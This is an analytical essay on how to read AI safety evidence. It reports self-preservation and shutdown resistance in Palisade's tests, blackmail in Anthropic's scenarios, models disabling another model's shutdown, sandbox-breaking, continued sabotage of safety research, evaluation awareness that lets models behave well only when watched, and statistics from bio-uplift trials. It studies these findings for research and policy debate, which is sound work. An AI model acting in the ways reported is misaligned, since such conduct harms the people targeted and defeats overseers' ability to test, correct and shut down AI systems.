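Palisade didn't accept that unclear instructions explain everything, because it had also tried clearer wording, including a prompt that put allowing the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, resistance mostly fell but didn't disappear, and with Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test, found that they worked less well than its own, and took this as more evidence that models are oversensitive to wording. That is a reasonable answer for o3, but it doesn't address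 Grok 4, which DeepMind hadn't tested and which seems to have ignored an instruction few people would call ambiguous.

Commenters on the DeepMind post also disagreed about what would count as worrying. One argued that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model will tend to avoid shutdown whatever its goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. On this view, DeepMind had shown only that today's models give even more weight to explicit instructions, and nobody can write an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut a model might find. A DeepMind researcher replied that if we can reliably set a model's goals and limits in plain language, much of the danger becomes manageable. They mostly agree about the data but disagree about whether instructions will keep working on more capable models, which no experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro could show.

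Another commenter brought up a result from Anthropic's June study that is harder to explain by ambiguity. The researchers removed the models' explicit goal and told them that their replacement had exactly the same aims, but most still blackmailed. Some reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had been good for it. Others doubted that the new system was equivalent, or made up rules that permitted self-preservation. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up, and they suspected a mixture.

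### The chimpanzee comparison

Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute thought that research on AI scheming, including the blackmail test, had a methods problem. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that much of the signing looked like a chimpanzee trying combinations of signs until a treat arrived.

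The institute's researchers think that AI scheming research has similar flaws. It has relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, and described models in terms that assume intentions. It has also rarely stated a null hypothesis, the boring explanation that an experiment should be able to rule out. The researchers conclude that the methods don't support strong claims "either way", but they say they take the risk itself seriously.

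The complaint about anecdotes applies only partly to the blackmail tests, because Anthropic published rates for each model and ran variations, which Washoe's trainers never did. The complaint about the null hypothesis applies better. Here the null hypothesis is the story explanation, and a good control would measure how often a model blackmails in an equally dramatic story where it has nothing to gain. The researchers also point out that people dispute whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, and Anthropic had relied on that reasoning when it wrote that models "calculated" blackmail as the best path.

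### Follow-ups in 2026

By 2026 researchers were testing whether models would protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covered experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. The article also reported a Google DeepMind team's finding that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts left out language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Businesses almost never use such language in their real prompts.

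The Opus 4 scenario had a line of roughly that kind, so the DeepMind finding supports the story explanation, or at least the view that the prompt caused much of the behavior. But Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team, told Fortune that its prompts didn't stress goals at all. If that's right, emphasis on goals can't be the only trigger. Her scenario had its own cue, though, because the model learned that it had a friend and then that the friend was in danger, which is another familiar story.

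### In Congress and on television

Rep. Neal Dunn's question at the House hearing of 25 June 2025 seems to have merged two experiments. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (U.S. House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he describes Claude trying to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". That description fits Palisade's test of o3 better than Anthropic's scenario. He then discusses the blackmail, stressing that it was an experiment and complaining that Claude made no effort to check the damaging information before using it.

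Jack Clark's reassurance that AI companies "do this safety research and publish it openly" was strange. Openness is good for Congress, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system would use Dunn's banking data against him. The system card gave a more relevant answer. The testers had removed every option except blackmail and acceptance, and Opus 4 preferred ethical options when it had them.

In his opening statement, Clark had told the committee that the blackmail came from "an extreme experimental situation" and hadn't appeared in the real world. He didn't mention the two-option design. He also used the result to argue for export controls on chips and more federal testing, saying that America could manage such behaviour at home but not in China. He later told Dunn that Congress wouldn't know if Chinese models behaved this way. Yet Anthropic had just published a blackmail rate of 79% for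 a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, the lowest of the five rates that Nolan listed. Clark may have had future models in mind, including ones that outsiders can't test.

Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Alex had chosen "to save itself and, essentially, kill the human" in the emergency-alert version. Clark started to explain that Anthropic puts models into extreme edge cases. Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes", and Clark agreed. The exchange was accurate, but anyone who heard only the last part would not learn how contrived the scenario was.

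David Sacks gave the sceptic's version on television in April 2026. As quoted by Fox Business, he said that the researchers had to "iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the blackmail. Anthropic's system card gives no such count for the test. The closest figure is "dozens of task variants" across all its self-preservation tests on Opus 4, which isn't a count of prompt revisions. Defenders of the study have themselves spoken of hundreds of iterations, so Sacks's number is plausible. Anthropic was also open about having built the scenario to produce blackmail.

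If Sacks is right about the iterations, we can learn very little from the 84% and 96% figures about how often models meet situations in which they would blackmail someone. Researchers who keep revising a scenario until a model misbehaves will get a high rate from a fairly safe model as well as a dangerous one. But the iterations don't explain everything. Anthropic first reported the scenario for its own models, and models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek then blackmailed at similar rates, so the result can't be due to a quirk of Claude.

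Sacks also said that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the set-up. But Opus 4 accepted its replacement in 16% of runs in the May test, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 21% of runs in the June test. The prompt pushed the models toward blackmail, but nobody instructed them to threaten anyone.

Sacks's third point was that a year had passed without any examples "in the wild". Clark had told Congress much the same in 2025, so the two sides agreed on this. The lack of examples isn't strong evidence for either explanation. Few companies give an AI agent a secret about the person who is about to shut it down, so we should expect few cases of blackmail even if the goal explanation is right. The AI agents that broke into real computer systems later in 2026 didn't blackmail anybody, so they don't prove him wrong on this point.

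The other side made mistakes too. On the same programme, Betsy Atkins said that every one of the models "went outside of their credentials and permissions" and got into systems they weren't authorised to enter. In the blackmail scenario, however, the testers had given the model access to the emails. That is arguably more worrying for a business, because the model could find material for blackmail without breaking any access rules.

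The best reply to Sacks is that the tests are contrived because they are meant to find which situations produce bad behaviour, and a situation that is unlikely today can become common once companies give agents more access and longer assignments. On this view, it is normal for the search to take hundreds of iterations. That seems to me a good defence of running the tests, but it doesn't justify quoting 96% as if it were a forecast. One improvement would be to measure and publish how long skilled people need to get blackmail out of each model, so that people debating the difficulty of the search could refer to a result.

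### Evaluation awareness

Dunn then asked Clark whether a Chinese model could act one way for six months and then change. Clark said yes, because a developer can plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. He thought checking one model for this would take an Anthropic team a month. Even without a planted trigger, a model may act differently in a test if it detects that it is being tested.

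Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes good behaviour ambiguous, because a model that passes a safety test may be safe or may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the problem in its tests of models before they come out. In one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises the institute's own post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

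Another invented example shows why that could matter. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it will misbehave in only 2% of all runs. It then has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure, whereas it would have no realistic chance if it never suspected a test. Evaluation awareness therefore makes a common harm look rare, and clean tests are weak evidence about rare harms.

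The 96% figure shows how often a model considers that it might be in a test. A model can consider this without concluding that it's true, and can conclude that it's true and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. Few people have measured how the thought affects behaviour.

Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 are a good example of the difficulty. Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The model's conduct could have improved greatly, or the drop could partly reflect better detection of tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion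 of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is built on the same underlying model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

A more direct way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it's being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on a coding task that invited cheating, by adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still better evidence of the effect of awareness than a count of how often a model mentions tests, because the experimenter changed one thing and compared the results.

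Anthropic's published figures don't answer the question. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, researchers looking inside the model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's choices, or in which direction.

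Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing a model's awareness of a test made covert misbehaviour more common and that adding awareness made it less common. But in one study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that reasoned a lot about how testers would score them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of what a model believes the test is looking for. A model that takes a warning to be an obstacle in a puzzle may try to get around it, much as Gemini did with the shutdown notice. A sceptic could fairly argue that the blackmail tests may have made models look worse in the same way. Even so, the models that did better in OpenAI's tests tended to do better in real use, which suggests that those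 tests are still good for comparing models.

Testers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. According to the post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which in effect means that its test had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

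AISI faced a similar problem when it tested whether several Claude models would sabotage safety research. It found no unprompted sabotage, but gave growing evaluation awareness as one reason for caution about the result. It also placed models partway through a sabotage attempt, which Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. The 7% is easier to interpret than the absence of unprompted sabotage, because a model that continues the sabotage has shown that it will do so in some circumstances, even if it suspects a test. A model that does nothing wrong may be behaving well only because it suspects one.

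Bad behaviour can be harmful even when the model thinks the situation is fake. During one of the institute's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replications of the test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

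## Studies of AI help with biology: what "no significant difference" shows

Studies of AI help with biology have mostly given reassuring results, but like the alarming results of the blackmail tests, they are hard to interpret. Several uplift studies have found no statistically significant difference between people who had an AI system and people who had only the internet. Sceptics about the risk cite this as evidence that AI doesn't help, while people who worry about it reply that the studies were too small to tell. That is true of some of the studies, but whether a study is large enough depends on the size of the effect someone is worried about.

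### What a null result means

A null result is a finding of no harm or no statistically significant difference. By convention, a difference is significant if its P value is below 0.05. The P value is the probability that luck would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. A P value of 0.64 means that luck would produce such a difference 64% of the time if AI had no effect. It doesn't mean that there is a 64% chance that AI has no effect.

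Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of people and the size of the effect, and it falls when people's scores vary a lot. On pass-or-fail tasks, it also falls when hardly anyone passes. Because power depends on the size of the effect, the same trial could be almost certain to detect a tenfold improvement but have little chance of detecting a doubling.

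A study's power can be used to calculate the likelihood ratio of a null result. Suppose a study has 80% power to detect some effect. If the effect exists, the study will miss it 20% of the time. If AI has no effect, the study will give a null result 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, so a reader who gave the effect a 50% chance should lower that to about 17%. With only 20% power, the ratio would be 0.84, and the same reader should lower it only to about 46%.

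To show that AI has no important effect, researchers have to choose the smallest effect that would matter, preferably in advance. They then have to show that their whole 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, lies below it. Makers of generic drugs do a version of this when they show that their product delivers nearly the same dose as the original. In biosecurity the hard part is choosing the threshold, because there is no agreement on how much extra help from AI would be dangerous.

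### RAND and OpenAI, January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reports the final results of a RAND study of chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve main teams of three people had seven weeks to write a plan for a fictional attacker. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference with a P value of 0.64.

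RAND accurately called the plans "statistically indistinguishable", but it also made the much stronger claim that planning such an attack was beyond what the chatbots could help with. The team scores in the report imply a 95% interval for the effect of a chatbot that runs from about 1.25 points worse to about 0.8 points better. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if a chatbot added at least 1.4 points or so, an improvement of about 40% on an average of 3.5.

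With only 12 teams in the main comparison, the differences between them could easily have hidden a modest effect of AI. One of the four teams without a chatbot spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. RAND also ran three extra teams outside the main comparison. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15. The other team was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and got the highest score, though mostly by reading academic papers carefully. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

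RAND had other evidence for its conclusion, some of it stronger than the P value. The experts rated none of the plans as good enough to work. Several teams complained that their chatbot refused to answer or that checking its answers took too long. This suggests that those chatbots, with their safeguards on, weren't much use to those teams, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that never refuses. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND had overstated its results when it announced that the models "do not increase the risk" of an attack, because RAND had tested only planning.

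OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also got GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written research tasks, and specialists who didn't know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy than those without it, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students. OpenAI found that neither difference was statistically significant.

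The two organisations drew almost opposite lessons from their null results. RAND took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the chatbots couldn't help. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information" about biological threats, and that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. It added that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but in a test for danger, missing a real effect could do far more harm.

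### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that OpenAI's result should have counted as significant. OpenAI had used a Bonferroni correction, which reduces the risk of false positives by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. It compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, in five tasks, for two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive without a correction would be about 92%. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, a result needed a P value below 0.001.

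Marcus argued that this correction is for fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whatever turns up. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI partly supports him in a footnote, which acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that. Walsh later wrote more broadly that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote covers only total accuracy.

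The correction also greatly reduced the study's statistical power. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the usual threshold has roughly a 55% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. At a threshold of 0.001, the chance falls below 10%. A company that wants a "tripwire" for danger, as OpenAI did, shouldn't use a test that misses moderate effects nine times out of ten. Marcus's criticism seems right here. But OpenAI would have had a stronger case for a single test of total accuracy if it had committed to that test before seeing the data, and Marcus recommended a larger study with one pre-registered test.

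His other statistical arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin flips have only a 1 in 32 chance of all coming up tails. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent the way coin flips are. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

Marcus also picked out one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and described this as experts being four times more likely to succeed. If GPT-4 made no difference and five people succeeded, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test, P = 0.17). So this result does not prove that GPT-4 helped. It is also the most striking of ten such comparisons, and quoting it alone is the kind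 of selection that a Bonferroni correction is meant to discourage.

But the pair isn't evidence of safety either. If GPT-4 really did raise the success rate from 4% to 16%, a comparison of two groups of 25 people would reach significance only about a fifth of the time. OpenAI would have needed at least 75 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

### The Active Site trial

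The largest trial so far is much better designed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The AI companies' safety filters were off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that used low-risk materials and stood in for steps in making a virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

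Before collecting data, the researchers pre-registered their main measure, the share of people who completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and also with AI more than doubling it.

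The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that about 75 people per group would detect with 90% power. At the success rates they actually got, a rough calculation with the normal approximation gives the trial 80% power only if AI raised completion from 6.6% to about 20%. The researchers similarly calculated 73% power if AI tripled the odds of completion, which means a rise to about 17%, and 36% power if it doubled them, a rise to about 12%.

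For a doubling of the odds, the likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore about 0.67. A reader who initially thought a doubling was as likely as no effect should now give it a probability of about 40%. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.28, and starting from equal odds again, the probability falls to about 22%. These figures use only the fact that the result wasn't significant. The group with AI also did slightly worse than the other group, which counts a bit more against a large effect.

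The trial's interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. For these people and these models, that rules out a benefit of 15 points, which a co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), gave as an example of a larger benefit that a future trial might find. It doesn't rule out a doubling from about 6.6% to 13%. Whether a doubling from such a low base matters depends on how many people might try to make a weapon, which no laboratory trial can measure.

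The low completion rate is good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not let a large share of novices do this work within eight weeks, even though the trial can't show how much the AI helped. The experts and skilled forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected 27% of people with AI to finish. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

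### Signs of a modest effect

On the individual tasks, however, the AI group had a higher success rate in four out of five. The clearest gap was on one of the core tasks, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). A journalist could therefore accurately report the effect on this task as significant or not significant, depending on which participants they counted.

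The result for all participants is safer to rely on. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who kept turning up are a selected set, and AI may have affected who stayed. The researchers also ran separate tests on four tasks and decided in advance not to correct for multiple testing, because each task reflects a different skill. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would have been 0.0125, and neither P value would have met it. Marcus had criticised OpenAI for using the correction, and someone else could criticise Active Site for leaving it out.

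Because so few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers decided after the fact to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. In the raw results for those three tasks, the AI group did slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results from the individual tasks.

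The AI group was also ahead at almost every intermediate step (21 of 22 in the paper, 16 of 17 in Active Site's plain-language summary). Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead is counted again at later steps.

All of the following sentences are true, and each side of the policy debate could quote some of them.

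| A true sentence about the trial | Who might quote it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer novices finished the core tasks with AI (5.2%) than without it (6.6%). | Someone arguing that the risk is low | The figures are four people and five people. |
| The trial's main, pre-registered test found no significant benefit from AI. | Someone arguing that the risk is low | The test had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. |
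| An average benefit of more than 2.6 times per task is unlikely. | Someone arguing that the risk is low | The models date from mid-2025, and a smaller benefit could still matter. |
| People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. | Someone arguing that the risk is growing | None of the four differences was significant among all participants. |
| Among regular attenders, AI significantly raised success on a core task. | Someone arguing that the risk is growing | The P value for all participants was 0.059. |
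| The pooled estimate is that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. | Someone arguing that the risk is growing | The range includes AI making people less successful, and the researchers added the analysis after the fact. |

Think tanks and campaigners quoted the trial selectively, as they had the RAND and OpenAI studies. A fair summary is that mid-2025 AI probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory but didn't make most of them competent. Active Site's summary is similar, though it says its evidence against a large effect gives only "some confidence".

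### Why AI didn't help more

If that summary is right, one explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills, which people learn by doing and watching and can't easily get from a chatbot. The participants' reports fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

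The other explanation is that the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the AI group's chat logs and notebooks. It looked at a core task that began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. The original trial had recorded 56 people as getting a key part of this step right, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped nearly four out of five.

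The new study found from the notebooks that many of the 56 had asked for several options, received the right one among them, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 people started lab work with a sound plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Many of the planning mistakes came from wrong advice by the AI models, and the study found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the 41% cautiously, because the people who used a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway, and the 29 who got the plan right may have been the more able participants. The study also didn't put novices back in the laboratory with newer models, so it is evidence about the advice, and we don't yet know how much laboratory results would improve with better advice.

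Still, the new study makes the null result more ambiguous for policy. If practical skill is the obstacle, the trial should remain reassuring for years, and governments could concentrate on who gets laboratory training. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial is reassuring about models that the companies have already replaced, and safeguards on the models matter more. Either explanation would have led to roughly the trial's result, and the two are compatible, so both are probably partly true.

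### The computer-based study

A study from the same month as the Active Site trial seems to show the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of hard biology questions and coding problems. ("In silico" means on a computer.) People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

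The interval's lower end is 2.63, so AI clearly helped on these tasks. The size of the effect is less clear. Performance rose about fourfold on the set where AI helped most, so the overall figure of 4.16 probably isn't a simple ratio of average scores. It more likely comes from a statistical model that measures accuracy in another way.

The design also had some weaknesses. Ten participants with no science background each answered many questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and usually did one coding task each, either with AI or without it. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. A few people also found some of the questions online. None of these problems looks big enough to produce a fourfold gap by itself.

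There are several reasons why both studies can be right:

- Answering hard questions is the part of the work that AI can do by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a novice could do well by copying the model's answer. Nobody can copy a laboratory result from a chatbot.
- The Active Site trial counted only people who completed three difficult tasks. Someone who did two of them perfectly and failed the third counted as a failure. The computer-based study gave credit for each question, so it could detect improvements that fell well short of complete success.
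- Participants answered many questions in the computer-based study, whereas the main result of the Active Site trial came down to nine successes. A large effect on questions is easy to detect, and a modest effect on a rare success is very hard to detect.
- Some participants in the computer-based study had experience of prompting or evaluating AI models. The Active Site participants had a four-hour introduction, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

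The last reason is the weakest, because the Active Site researchers found no significant relationship between how well people did on one of the core tasks and how much they used AI or how many images they uploaded. But people chose how much to use AI, so those who were struggling may have used it more.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hall's *Scientific American* article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

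People in policy debates call both results "uplift", which makes them seem to conflict more than they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main term because it doesn't specify the study design or exactly what the researchers estimated. The finding that AI makes novices four times as accurate on biology questions doesn't contradict the finding that it didn't significantly raise the share of novices who finished three laboratory tasks. Someone planning an attack would need to do both kinds of work, so a policymaker would be wrong to pick the study that looks more alarming, or more comforting, and ignore the other.

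### How developers' assessments changed

AI developers' own trials have become less reassuring since 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists a 2024 Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts that found no significant uplift. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and that people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang and colleagues, results like these contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3.

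The models improved a great deal between those trials, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because Anthropic ran a significance test in 2024 and reported plain ratios in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. A ratio of 2.53 from so few people could have a very wide confidence interval, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss RAND's null result because of its small sample while treating this ratio as precise.

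OpenAI also changed how it responded to a lack of proof, which in 2024 it had treated as a reason to call the risk mild. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards it had planned for models of "High" biological capability. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was adding the safeguards as a precaution.

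One reason is that written tests could no longer clearly rule out danger. Until 2025, models did worse than biologists on these tests, which was decent evidence that they couldn't replace expert help. Then OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. After that, as METR explains, developers needed trials with real people, which take much longer.

Anthropic's trials in 2026 involved more people. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial of 33 biologists with PhDs. On a planning task where a perfect score was 1, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. With 33 people, a null result would have been ambiguous, but a significant one suggests that the effect on written planning was large. The result doesn't show how much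 AI would help the same biologists in the lab.

Laboratory trials other than Active Site's have been very small. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* comparison includes a 2025 pilot with five people in each group, whose results tended to favour AI. With groups that small, three successes in one group and none in the other would give a one-sided P value of about 0.08. The pilot could help researchers design a bigger trial, but it had little chance of reaching significance unless the effect was very large.

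Developers still sometimes treat a null result as proof of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a study in which 20 people wrote laboratory protocols for experts to grade. It acknowledges that the sample was small, the result was not statistically significant and one participant was a significant outlier. It then states that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

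The data can't support that statement. Even if the 20 people formed just two groups of ten, the study would have had 80% power only for an improvement of more than one standard deviation, enough to put the average person with AI ahead of roughly 87% of the people without it. Anything smaller would probably have gone undetected, including effects most biosecurity experts would call material. The developer may be right that its models offer little help, but the results would probably have been much the same if they offered quite a lot.

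## Why people who start from different views read the same result differently

A developer can treat a null result from a 20-person study as proof of safety, while a biosecurity expert treats it as a sign that the study was too small. They may have started with different beliefs, or they may disagree about how the test works or how far to trust the people who ran it. Or one of them may be engaging in motivated reasoning, judging the evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want. Only motivated reasoning is a bias, but the claim that readers' prior views and interests decide how they read an ambiguous result doesn't separate it from the other causes.

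### Different priors

If two readers agree about how probable a result would be under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule has them multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so they always move in the same direction. They may still end up far apart, like the two readers of the clean safety test who started at 20% and 80%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 would have brought them down to about 0.25% and 4%, close enough to agree on most policies.

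A moderately strong result can widen the gap between two readers. They might agree that the result is five times as likely if a danger is real as if it isn't. If one initially gave the danger a 1% chance and the other gave it 20%, they would move to about 5% and 56%. Before the result, neither would have supported a rule that applies only to dangers that are more likely than not. Afterward the second reader would support it and the first would not, though neither has made a mistake.

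### Different beliefs about the test or the tester

Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who says a coyote walked past her house. You believe her because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she says it was a polar bear, you assume she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. Both reports are the same kind of evidence from the same witness, and you accept only the one that fits what you already thought. That looks like confirmation bias, but a sensible person would do the same.

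How far an AI evaluation result should change readers' minds depends partly on how much they trust whoever reports it. Suppose a company announces that its new model has dangerous hacking skills, and two readers had each put the chance of this at 20%. One trusts the company, and thinks it would make the announcement 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The other suspects the company of hyping its products and puts those figures at 80% and 60%. The likelihood ratio is 8 for the trusting reader, who should now think the claim is 67% likely, and about 1.3 for the suspicious reader, who should rise only to 25%.

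The same result can also move reasonable people in opposite directions. Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved much better in Anthropic's sandbox tests than Mythos 5 had, but it also voiced more suspicion of being tested. Suppose two readers each start out 50% confident that such a model is unsafe. One thinks a safe model would do this well 60% of the time and an unsafe one only 20% of the time, so the good result lowers their belief that the model is unsafe to 25%. The other agrees about the safe model but thinks an unsafe one would do this well 90% of the time, because it would probably recognise the test and behave well. The same result raises that reader's belief to 60%.

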